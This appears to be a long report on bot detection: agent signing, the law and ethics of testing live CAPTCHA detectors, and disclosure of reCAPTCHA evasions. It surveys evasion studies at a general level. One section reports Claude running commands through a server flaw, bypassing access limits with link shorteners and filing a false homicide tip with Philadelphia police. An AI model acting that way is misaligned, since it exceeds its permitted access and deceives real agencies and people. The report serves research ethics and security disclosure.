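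Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* argues that PACT does nothing about agents that act with no person behind them. Mozilla's design allows an agent's operator to vouch for it, but each site would decide whether to accept that. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a separate system that would let sites admit such agents and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. In mid-2026 PACT was a design under discussion, and Mozilla wrote that the whole system still needed a rigorous security analysis.

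### Signed identities for declared agents

Honest bots instead need a way to prove their identity. A bot's name and network address are not enough, because anyone can copy the name it sends with its requests, and cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. Under Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key at an address on its own domain and signs each request with the matching private key. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

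A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. The draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), states that a signature does not show whether the agent is benign, and that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but sites that stored the old list will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copy.

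A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare already checks signatures across its network and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service already sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well.

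Experience with verified bots has shown that identity alone does not guarantee good behaviour. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced in October that the company would therefore keep checking whether these bots respect a site's stated preferences and slow down when told to.

Many people may use the same agent, which makes it hard for a site to stop one abuser without blocking the rest. Sites can now act on a single account behind a shared agent using a hashed user ID, a code that stands for the account without naming it, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). This allows limits per user, but a code that stays the same from visit to visit would also let a site track that user's activity.

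The objection about competition is that sites may admit the agents of a few famous companies and block everyone else's. Any operator can sign without permission, but a small operator's key has no reputation. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome. One of the draft's two authors works there, and the company offers site owners tools to identify agents, decide which to admit, and charge them for access (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). The other works at Google, which sells bot detection and operates its own agents.

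Signing can keep honest agents from being mistaken for attackers. But it is voluntary, and a bot meant to pass for a person will not sign its requests, so the site still needs a detector to judge it.

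## When testing a live detector is permissible

Researchers have usually tested live bot detectors without asking the vendor. Whether they may do so depends on law, contract and ethics, and a test can be acceptable under one but not another. For example, the data company hiQ used bots to collect public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022, a US appeals court doubted that hiQ had broken the federal computer-crime law, but in November a lower court held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ later accepted a judgment of $500,000. A test can also be unethical even if it is lawful and breaches no contract, for instance because it wastes strangers' time.

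### Three places to run a test

| Where the bot goes | Who has agreed | Who has not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own page | The researcher | The vendor, and anyone else who visits | Ousat and colleagues |
| A partner's site | The site's owner | The vendor and the site's customers | The 2022 reCAPTCHA study |
| A third party's site | Nobody | The site, its vendor and its users | Wiefling and colleagues |

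A test on the researcher's own page is not fully private, because every visit reaches the vendor's servers and may end up in the detector's training data. The test may also involve bystanders. Ousat and colleagues kept their pages open to the public for more than eight months before the final tests so that the detectors would see some realistic traffic, and the pages received ordinary visits several times a week.

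Testing a detector on a partner's site can affect the site's customers. reCAPTCHA adapts to the traffic on each site, so if a shop gets 200 real visits a day and a researcher adds 20 bot visits, about 9% of the traffic it adapts to is artificial. If it learns from those visits, it may misjudge some of the shop's customers. The owner can accept the harm to the business but can't consent on the customers' behalf.

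### Who bears the harm

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is the usual starting point for research ethics in computer security. It has four principles. Respect for persons means getting people's consent, or having a good reason for going without it. Beneficence means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open about methods.

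USENIX Security, a major security conference, builds on these principles. Authors must include an ethics appendix covering who the work could affect, the possible harms, what the authors did about those harms, and why they went ahead. Reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if a university ethics board raised no objection. This matters for tests of bot detectors because many boards review only research on human subjects and may never look at an experiment on a classifier.

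The vendor's lack of consent is a weak objection to a test on the researcher's own page. The vendor loses some computing time and perhaps some reputation. The 800 attempts that Ousat and colleagues made to compare language models were 8% of the monthly allowance Google gives any free client. A vendor that could veto tests would be most tempted to block the ones most likely to find flaws, while the public has an interest in knowing whether detectors work and whom they shut out. The objection gets stronger as the number of visits grows, because the visits could corrupt the detector's training data and affect the many clients who share it.

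A test may also harm other people on the researcher's network. Plesner and colleagues ran a bot until reCAPTCHA v2 began treating its IP address as suspicious. If a student residence had shared that address, everyone there might have had to solve extra puzzles. This harm is easy to overlook because the people affected don't know about the experiment. Researchers can easily avoid it by using a separate address.

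Another concern is that paying solver services supports businesses whose other customers include thieves. But the 3,700 attempts that Ousat and colleagues bought would have cost at most $18.50, which seems too little to keep a solver service in business.

Tests on third parties' sites are much harder to justify. Wiefling and colleagues needed believable Facebook accounts for their invented people, so they trained these accounts further by hand, which included sending friend requests. They preferred female identities because real users accepted requests and messages from them more often. Facebook suspended six of the accounts for suspicious activity. The users who accepted a request had befriended somebody who did not exist, and some may have shown a research team posts they meant only for friends. Under the principle of respect for persons, the lack of consent from these users is a more serious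 problem than the lack of consent from Facebook.

There was still a case for the study. The services do not rent out their login checks, so the researchers could not have installed one on their own page, and they argued that secrecy about such checks kept smaller services from adopting them. These reasons justify the logins better than the friend requests. The researchers' accounts on the other seven services involved far less contact with strangers, and without Facebook the study would still have covered seven of its eight services.

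A test that sends messages to strangers can harm them, even if the messages are polite. In 2021, researchers from Princeton and Radboud University emailed website owners under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy law. Some owners of small sites took the emails as a legal threat and worried about paying for a lawyer. The principal investigator apologised. A bot that fills in a shop's contact form or reserves a product can similarly burden the shop, because somebody has to answer the message or put the product back on sale.

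### A test that ended on a police website

Researchers who use browser agents also have to consider what the agent might do on its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, took unintended actions on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link shorteners to bypass limits on its web access, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency.

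Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to submit an invented tip about having seen someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

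The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they still objected that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

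A test of a live bot detector can go wrong if the agent is restricted only by a list of forbidden actions, because it may find a harmful action that is not on the list. A researcher whose agent needs to visit only seven test pages can block every other network address, so that a badly worded instruction cannot send it elsewhere. Somebody also has to read the logs while the test is running. Otherwise, a shop could ship orders to invented customers for two months before anyone noticed.

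### Computer-crime law in the United States

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), it is a federal offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeding authorised access" in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose did not matter. It left open whether only technical barriers can limit authorised access or whether contracts can too.

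*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert, 2020) predicted a narrow ruling and argued that it would improve security in the long run. At the time, US appeals courts disagreed about the meaning of the Act, so extracting a model through its answers might be legal in one part of the country and a crime in another. The ruling reduced the legal risk for researchers who send queries through an interface open to them. It helps less with poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, because a separate part of the Act covers intentional damage to data. Test visits can also enter training data, but a researcher who only wants to measure the detector does not intend any damage.

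Lawyers still disagree about whether a bot detector is a gate. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that a CAPTCHA is more like a speed bump, since anyone may open the page and the check only slows down automated visits. The hiQ decision supports this view for public pages, because the appeals court doubted that the Act applied even though LinkedIn had used technical measures against bots. However, in 2010 prosecutors charged the operators of Wiseguy Tickets with getting past CAPTCHAs to buy tickets in bulk. A judge let the case go ahead and the operators pleaded guilty, but the charges came eleven years before Van Buren.

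Testing on pages behind a login is riskier. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that Comet passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had worked around a technical block. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win, because Perplexity had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. The appeals court then put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning survives, researchers who send a bot into their own account on someone else's site can't count on their ownership of the account as permission, at least once the site has told them to stop.

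Testing on one's own page carries little risk under the CFAA because the researcher controls the page and the visits reach the vendor through an interface it built to receive them. A partner's written permission gives much the same protection on the partner's site. On a third party's site, the risk is low for public pages but substantial for testing that involves accounts.

Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It gives researchers no rights in court. States have their own computer-crime laws, and companies can still sue under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. A bot's high score may also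 not count as a "security flaw". Google classified the 2022 group's findings as intended behaviour, although a prosecutor would not have to accept that.

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans circumventing bot checks and other controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, but only for public events at venues with room for more than 200 people. The Act exempts research that is necessary to identify and analyse flaws in those controls, if its purpose is to advance computer security or help develop a security product. This exemption applies only to the BOTS Act, so a ticket site could still sue the researcher for breach of contract.

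### Whether a bot detector protects a copyrighted work

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 with encrypted films in mind. If a bot detector is such a measure, evading one could be illegal even where the CFAA permits it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, Google's complaint against the data company SerpApi sought between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every successful visit as one act, an experiment with 300 successful visits would cost between $60,000 and $750,000.

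In 2018, a federal court in California let Ticketmaster pursue a section 1201 claim against Prestige Entertainment, which had used bots to buy tickets. The court accepted that a CAPTCHA could control access to Ticketmaster's copyrighted pages.

Google had less success with SearchGuard, the system it launched in January 2025 to keep bots out of its search results. On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims for two reasons. Many search results contain no copyrighted material, and the judge permanently ruled out section 1201 claims for those. Others include licensed images, but the statute requires the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not shown that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard.

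PPC Land reports that the judge thought Google had adequately alleged circumvention, despite SerpApi's argument that it never circumvented anything. The judge's reason was that SerpApi allegedly made automated queries look human and passed a solved challenge to browsers that had never solved it. Most evasion tests also make automated queries look human, and tests of solver services resemble passing on a solved challenge.

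Google amended its complaint and cited agreements with a licensing partner, a content provider and Reddit, along with its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) replied in its motion to dismiss that Google had paraphrased the agreements without quoting them. It argued that a duty to prevent "unauthorized access" might only mean protecting Google's internal servers from hackers. The judge dismissed the case again in November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that this ruling did not make scraping lawful, and that Google had until 30 November to try again before the loss became final.

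A federal court in New York also let Reddit pursue most of its case over the same system. Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity for taking its posts from Google's results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to public pages. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for a home's residents. The court also found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to use such measures, because Reddit described specific terms of its agreement with Google. Google's original complaint had not described such terms. The claim against SerpApi covers both using and supplying a circumvention tool, while the claim against Perplexity covers only using one.

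Despite the different outcomes, both courts accepted that posing as a person can be circumvention. They differed mainly on whether the plaintiff had shown the copyright owner's permission. This was a problem for Google because a search engine displays other people's work. A shop that wrote its own product pages would not have that problem, so a researcher who sent bots there would be in a position closer to Prestige's than to SerpApi's. None of these rulings is final. They came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

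Section 1201 is much less of a risk when researchers test a detector on their own page or a partner's site. Circumvention means bypassing a measure without the copyright owner's authority, and the owner of the page has given it. The site's consent therefore protects the researcher under Section 1201 even if the vendor objects. However, the vendor's script is a separate copyrighted work, and reverse-engineering it raises separate questions. There is an exemption for good-faith security research, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of whoever runs the computer, so it offers little protection for tests on strangers' sites.

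### Britain and the European Union

British law is stricter as written. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act contains no defence for security research and sets no minimum level of harm for an offence. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Until Parliament passes one, a researcher in Britain depends on permission and on prosecutors' judgement of the public interest.

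A 2013 directive requires EU countries to punish intentional access to computer systems "without right" if the intruder breaches a security measure, though they may exempt minor cases. Access is not "without right" if the system's owner permits it, so the offence does not cover access to a partner's site with the partner's permission. National laws differ on what researchers may do without permission. Belgium has protected them since 2023 if they do no more than necessary, act without intent to harm and promptly report what they find. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in late 2025. A researcher who tests sites in several countries has to satisfy the strictest of those countries' laws.

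Data-protection law also applies, because a score relates to a particular visitor. In April 2026 Google changed its legal role for reCAPTCHA from controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, to processor, which handles the data on the client's behalf. The site's owner is now responsible for having a lawful reason to use the data. A partner who gives a researcher scores for real customers therefore takes on a legal risk, and a careful researcher would ask only for the test bots' scores.

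### What vendors' terms allow

Testing a detector on one's own page is safest under criminal law, but it is also where a contract most clearly applies, because anyone who installs the detector has agreed to the vendor's terms. Google Cloud's terms forbid clients to reverse engineer its services or try to extract their source code, except where the law overrides the ban. Google's general terms, which apply to anyone with a Google account, also prohibit fake accounts and bypassing protective measures.

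It is debatable whether a test of evasion counts as reverse engineering. A client who sends a bot to their own page and reads its score is using the product much as Google intended, and may just want to know whether it works. Sending thousands of systematically varied visits to copy the model is what the ban is meant to prevent. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the program learns which behavior gets a good score without reconstructing the detector.

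Under the EU's software directive, someone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works, even if a contract forbids it. This rule might cover the reCAPTCHA script that Google sends to the browser, but probably not the classifier that calculates the score, because the classifier runs on Google's servers and clients have no copy of it.

Some software contracts also contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish performance tests. A client bound by one could be allowed to test the detector but still breach the contract by publishing the evasion rate.

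Terms bind only those who have accepted them. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), which SerpApi cites in its motion, a California court found that Meta's terms, as worded, did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Visiting a shop's public page may therefore not create a contract with the shop or its vendor, but opening an account there usually does. Wiefling and colleagues opened accounts under invented names, which sites such as Facebook forbid.

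Breaking a vendor's terms of service to test its detector is probably not a crime in the United States. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to open fictitious accounts on job sites to look for discrimination, and the court held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The sites could still close the accounts or sue. A breach of contract is not always unethical either. If a vendor could ban unfavourable tests by writing the ban into its terms, nobody outside the company could check its claims. A researcher can reasonably accept the risk of losing an account or being sued, but has less right to accept that risk for a partner, whose shop may lose its detector if the vendor cancels the account.

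### Promises not to sue

A safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules, removes some of this risk. Many companies include one in their bug-bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws, but these programmes often exclude the way a model behaves. In that case, a researcher who gets a bot past the detector earns no bounty and may not be protected by the safe harbour either.

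In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments, a legal one not to sue researchers and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. The technical one would matter more for bot detection, because a detector automatically lowers a suspicious bot's score or blocks its account, whereas someone has to decide to sue. If the vendor exempted the account from these penalties, it would protect the researcher but spoil the experiment, because the bot would no longer face the same penalties as a real attacker. The vendor could avoid this problem by restoring the account after the test.

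Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for a section 1201 exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Office refused in October 2024, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and account suspensions, which an exemption would not remove.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to sue over it. A bot detector is a machine-learning system, so its vendor could adopt the safe harbour, but it binds only the companies that do. A researcher who tests reCAPTCHA on a shop's site would therefore need both Google and the shop to adopt it, because otherwise Google could enforce its own terms or the shop could complain about the bots.

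## Reporting and publishing an evasion

A researcher who has got a bot past a live detector has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much detail to give. Computer-security researchers have customs for this, but they developed them for bugs that a programmer can find and fix, and a high score for a bot is often a different kind of mistake.

### Vulnerability, abuse or expected error

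ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as behaviour of a product that violates a security policy, even an unwritten one. In *Cracking reCAPTCHA, Turbo Intruder style*, Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, describes a clear example. Google intends each reCAPTCHA token to work only once, but Kettle found that a token could work several times if the copies arrived almost simultaneously, an error that a programmer could correct.

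An abuse risk is a feature that works as designed but lets somebody do harm. One example in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* is an app that lets people check which of their friends use it. If the app didn't limit these checks, a spammer could build a large database of users. The app's maker would keep the feature and add a limit. reCAPTCHA v3's scores fit this definition of an abuse risk, because clients need them and an attacker can train a bot on them.

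An expected error is a mistake that the classifier makes at a rate the client has accepted. If a detector misses 5% of bots, a bot that gets in once in 20 visits reveals nothing new. According to *What is an abuse risk?*, Google sorts incoming reports in much the same way, into security vulnerabilities, significant abuse risks and non-issues.

An evasion becomes more than an expected error when an attacker can repeat it at will. The 5% miss rate is an average over the bots that visit now. Suppose 10,000 bots visit a site and 500 get in. If half of them adopt a method that works 90% of the time, 4,750 get in. The classifier and threshold are the same, but the client never agreed to miss 47.5% of bots. A repeatable evasion is therefore at least an abuse risk. It arguably also meets the ISO definition of a vulnerability, since a bot detector's whole security policy is to keep bots out. As a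 precedent, the US vulnerability database has an entry for Proofpoint's spam filter because its scores were readable.

A vendor can also mistake a real vulnerability for an expected error. In January 2018 the researcher Andrés Riancho reported a way to bypass reCAPTCHA that exploited how some websites passed a visitor's answer on to Google. According to Packet Storm's *Google patches reCAPTCHA bypass vulnerability*, Google first sent him a standard page explaining that reCAPTCHA sometimes accepts wrong answers on purpose. Google later fixed the flaw.

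### Why the usual deadline fits badly

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes only after the vendor corrects it. Publishing at once would tell attackers about the flaw while every customer still had it, but promising to wait indefinitely would let the vendor ignore the report. Researchers therefore usually set a deadline. The ISO/IEC 29147 standard does not prescribe one. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days customary. If the vendor issues a patch in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so users can install it.

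Bot detectors suit this procedure in one respect. The vendor runs the classifier on its own servers, so a fix protects every client at once, with nothing to install.

But there may be no single fix. Retraining shifts the boundary between bots and people, and a bot that passed 90% of the time may still pass 40% of the time afterwards. Since every classifier misses some bots, it is unclear how low the pass rate must fall before the vendor can call the problem fixed. Checking also takes many visits, because a few failed ones after an update prove little.

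The detector may also change several times within 90 days. The researcher may therefore publish a result about a detector that no longer exists, or the vendor may close the report because an unrelated update has temporarily lowered the bot's score.

Deciding whom to tell is also harder. A bot trained on one vendor's scores may get past another vendor's detector, so if a researcher notifies only Google, Cloudflare may learn about the problem from the paper. The clients suffer most of the damage, but there are too many of them to warn privately.

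### What researchers told Google

Researchers reported evasions to Google before reCAPTCHA v3 existed. In 2017 Kevin Bock and colleagues at the University of Maryland built unCaptcha, a program that solved v2's audio puzzles, then made a second version after Google changed the puzzles. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) describes a program that solved the picture puzzles. The table compares these two with Kettle's report and the main studies of v3 and v2 described earlier.

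| Work | Notice to Google before publication | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| unCaptcha, second version | About six months | Agreed to the release of the code |
| Akrout and colleagues | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Kettle | Eight months | Declined to fix it |
| *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* | More than a year | No visible change after seven months |
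| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | A support ticket | "Intended behavior/won't fix" |
| Ousat and colleagues | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| *Robot Visions* | Less than a month | None mentioned |

Google responded to the first version of unCaptcha by replacing spoken digits with spoken phrases and improving its detection of automated browsers. The phrases were easier for ordinary speech-recognition services, and the researchers reported that their success rate rose from 85% to about 90%. They told the reCAPTCHA team in June 2018, waited six months, and then released working code with the team's agreement. Google had ruled that the attack was outside its reward programme. The release was fair to Google because Google agreed to it, but the sites that relied on the audio puzzle had no say in the decision.

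A vendor may decline to fix even a discrete flaw, as happened in Kettle's case. Google asked for a video, then replied that it did not "think this attack is plausible in the wild", although Kettle had found the flaw on his own company's live site. After eight months he published the method and, with Reddit's permission, a demonstration on its registration page. An attacker could register about three accounts per solved CAPTCHA. PortSwigger's *Race condition attack unveiled* adds that the test used v3. Publication had a direct benefit because Kettle also explained how site owners could protect themselves, though he warned that some sites' architecture might make this impossible.

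The response to the 2022 study is harder to interpret. Stanislowski, who reports that the ticket was closed as "intended behavior", suggests that Google relies on v3 to adapt to such attacks over time. The phrase could also mean that Google intends clients to see scores, or that it expects the classifier to make some errors. Both are true, but neither explains why a trained program passes in 70% of its low-trust sessions.

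Akrout and colleagues published their paper in March 2019, about four months after reCAPTCHA v3 came out. The paper has no disclosure statement. They mention that advances in AI raise questions of safety and ethics, but say they do not answer them. They also name the software they used to get round reCAPTCHA's browser checks.

Ousat and colleagues were more careful about details, withholding their scripts, sensitive technical information and any instructions that would make misuse much easier. But they named the seven solver services they had tested and listed each one's price and success rate, which a buyer could use to choose a service. Their ethics statement doesn't mention notifying Google, Cloudflare or hCaptcha. Doing so would have taken little effort, even if they saw no reason to delay publication.

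Sivakorn and Gottlieb notified Google on 6 September 2026 and posted *Robot Visions* the same month, so Google had at most 24 days instead of the customary 90. That was too little time for Google to change much. But researchers had been publicly solving these picture puzzles since 2016, so waiting another two months to publish would probably not have protected anyone.

They withheld the program that solves live puzzles but released 1,000 labelled puzzles, videos of the program at work, and the written instructions an AI assistant can follow to solve a puzzle. Releasing the instructions seems at odds with their own warning that such instructions let people without technical skill defeat reCAPTCHA. In practice, an attacker would pay far less for a solver service. The services in the 2026 study charged at most half a cent per token, while each puzzle cost an average of 15 to 27 cents in model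 use.

### What vendors reward

A vendor's reward rules affect whether a researcher reports an evasion. In August 2018, Google began formally inviting reports of ways to bypass its abuse, fraud and spam systems, even when these were not strictly security vulnerabilities (Google, 2018). It later raised the top reward for abuse risks from $5,000 to $13,337 and specified that a report must lead to a change in the product's code (Google, 2020). A report of a missing limit is more likely to meet that condition than a report of a classifier's mistake, which Google might fix by retraining the model instead of changing the code.

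Google (2023) then added criteria for AI systems that seem to cover bot detectors. A report qualifies if an attacker can "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and use it for harm. Google's abuse rules contained the same criterion as of March 2025. Under those rules, a bot that reliably scores 0.9 might qualify, unless Google already knew about the method, but a single lucky visit would not. Once Google has closed one report as intended behaviour, a similar method reported later may count as known.

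The rules are less generous for model extraction. Google rewards someone who obtains the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, but not someone who makes an approximate copy, even though such a copy can be enough to plan an evasion.

Google's *reCAPTCHA accepting an invalid response to a challenge* explains that reCAPTCHA may accept a wrong answer from a visitor it considers human and reject a right one from a suspected bot. Google does not want reports of such cases, but asks for reports of an automated bot that can consistently bypass the challenges in a large number of cases. The bots in several of the studies above would meet that description, so Google invites more reports than its reply to the 2022 ticket suggests.

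In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, which users are supposed to report inside the product. An evasion of reCAPTCHA is none of these, so the exclusion does not show whether Google would pay for one.

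The top abuse reward, $13,337, is small compared with what an evasion can earn. A solver service that charges $3 per 1,000 tokens takes in that much after selling about 4.4 million of them. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for such services is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. A reward may persuade a student to report a method, but a successful solver service will earn more by continuing to use it.

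Confidentiality rules matter more to academic researchers, who need to publish. Google's general rules ask only for "reasonable advance notice", though it may withhold the reward from someone who publishes too soon. In its 2024 rules, hCaptcha promised to fix qualifying flaws within 90 days and critical ones within a day. In return, researchers had to keep the details private until the flaw was fixed, and could not post even a blurred video. That condition is reasonable for a coding mistake, but it could permanently stop researchers from publishing an evasion that no update fully stops. The penalty is exclusion from a programme that pays at most $1,000, so a researcher who wants to publish loses little by breaking the rule.

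### Whether to publish the method

Publishing an evasion most directly helps the detector's clients. A shop can't easily measure how many bots its detector misses, and vendors have little reason to advertise the figure. A published evasion rate may persuade the shop to add an email check or stop relying on a picture puzzle as its second defence. The shop needs the rate and a general explanation of the weakness, not a working bot, so this benefit is a stronger reason to publish the finding than to publish the method.

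Other researchers need some of the method because they cannot check a result they cannot repeat. In the 2021 solver study, the authors offered their code to researchers who asked. This prevents casual misuse, but the authors have to judge whether a stranger's request is genuine.

Publication may also push the vendor to act, though the evidence for this is mixed. Google patched Riancho's bypass before the details became public, and changed v2 after researchers reported a weakness in its treatment of cookies in 2016. A private report was enough in both cases, but not in Kettle's, and he hoped that publishing would persuade Google to take the flaw seriously. Bad publicity has limited effect when the vendor has no good fix, though it might still lead the vendor to give clients more realistic advice.

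Attackers clearly know some evasion methods already, as defenders of publication often point out. When Ousat and colleagues tested solver services, the services were selling tokens that passed v3. The same paper cites a report by Kasada, a bot-detection company, on 22 active groups that try stolen passwords in bulk. In that report, 65% of attacks used solver services and home internet connections rented as disguises. There is much less evidence that criminals have trained bots on reCAPTCHA's scores, so researchers can't assume that attackers already know every method they publish.

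The case for restraint is that a good description makes abuse easier, since somebody else can copy in a day a method that may have taken the researcher months to develop. Withholding the code used to make copying much harder, but AI models can now write code from a description. Sivakorn and Gottlieb produced their own live solver with AI-assisted coding, so an attacker could probably rebuild it from the paper in the same way. The things most worth withholding are those that took many live visits to obtain, such as a trained policy or a carefully tuned set of browser properties, because they remain hard to reproduce.

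Small sites also bear more of the risk. A bank can combine the score with its own records and has staff to notice a surge in fake accounts. A volunteer-run forum on the free tier may have only the score, and is less likely to read the paper. A researcher who expects publication to help clients should therefore write advice that a small site can follow without buying a second product.

### Short-lived methods and lasting weaknesses

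How much a delay helps depends on how long the method will keep working. Suppose publication causes an extra amount of abuse h per day for as long as the method works. If the method stops working T days after the researcher's report, and the researcher publishes after d days, then

extra abuse = h × (T − d), or zero if d is greater than T

If the next retraining stops a trained bot after 21 days, immediate publication causes 21h of extra abuse, where h is the extra abuse per day, and a 90-day wait causes none. If a weakness lasts three years (1,095 days), immediate publication causes 1,095h and a 90-day wait causes 1,005h. In the second case, the wait prevents only 8% of the extra abuse and leaves clients without a warning for 90 days.

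If an evasion method is short-lived, the researcher can wait until it stops working and then publish nearly everything, so that others can check the result. If the weakness is lasting, waiting achieves little unless the vendor is working on a change. It makes more sense to tell the vendor, publish the finding soon after the vendor replies, and hold back the tools for as long as they would work.

Trust in established Google accounts is a weakness of the second kind, since Google can't easily withdraw it. Waiting three months would therefore not have made the findings of Ousat and colleagues much safer to publish. Attackers also hardly need a paper to learn that a well-used account looks more human than a new one, so h is small.

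Training on scores is a mixture of the two. A trained bot may fail after the next update, but the attacker can retrain it the same way as long as clients can read scores. Publishing an expired policy is therefore fairly safe, but a complete, automated training program would remain useful to attackers. A researcher should also test an expired method more than once before releasing it. The vendor may undo a change, as happened in effect with the audio puzzles, and the method may still work against a competitor's detector.

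### Channels for AI flaws

Many other AI systems raise the same difficulty, because they can fail in harmful ways without containing a coding mistake. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form that lists the system and version, how to reproduce the problem and which policy it violates. Companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaws beyond security bugs and protect those who report in good faith. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company whose system might have the same flaw.

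The last proposal would be particularly useful for bot detection. A researcher with a bot that passes both reCAPTCHA and Turnstile now has to find the right contact at each company and may get conflicting demands about keeping the finding secret. A coordinator could set one disclosure date for all of them. It could also challenge a vendor that dismisses a report too quickly, as Google did with Riancho's.

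HackerOne's standard safe harbour, published in January 2026, addresses the legal risk but does not oblige a company to answer a report. Google now has a dedicated programme for AI flaws but has paid far less for them than for conventional ones. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025, about two years after first publishing criteria for them. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts payments across all its programmes at more than $17 million in 2025 alone. The difference partly reflects how much conventional software Google has, but it also shows how limited this way of reporting still is.

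A standard reporting form would need some changes for a bot detector. A chatbot user can often name the model and paste in the prompt that caused the problem, but a reCAPTCHA client doesn't know which version of the model produced a score. The report therefore has to give the date instead of the version, and an evasion rate over many visits instead of a single example.

### What to send the vendor and what to publish

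The vendor needs some details from the researcher that the public does not, including the site key and the times of the test visits. With these, the vendor can find the visits in its own records, see which signals led to the wrong scores, and remove the visits from its training data.

| Information | Report to the vendor | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, threshold, number of trials and evasion rate | Yes | Yes |
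| Results for an untrained bot and for real people | Yes | Yes |
| General explanation of the weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Site keys, exact times and network addresses | Yes | No |
| Scripts, browser settings and trained policy | Yes | Not while they work |
| Names of the most effective solver services | Yes | No |
| What clients can do in the meantime | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of notice and the vendor's reply | Already known | Yes |

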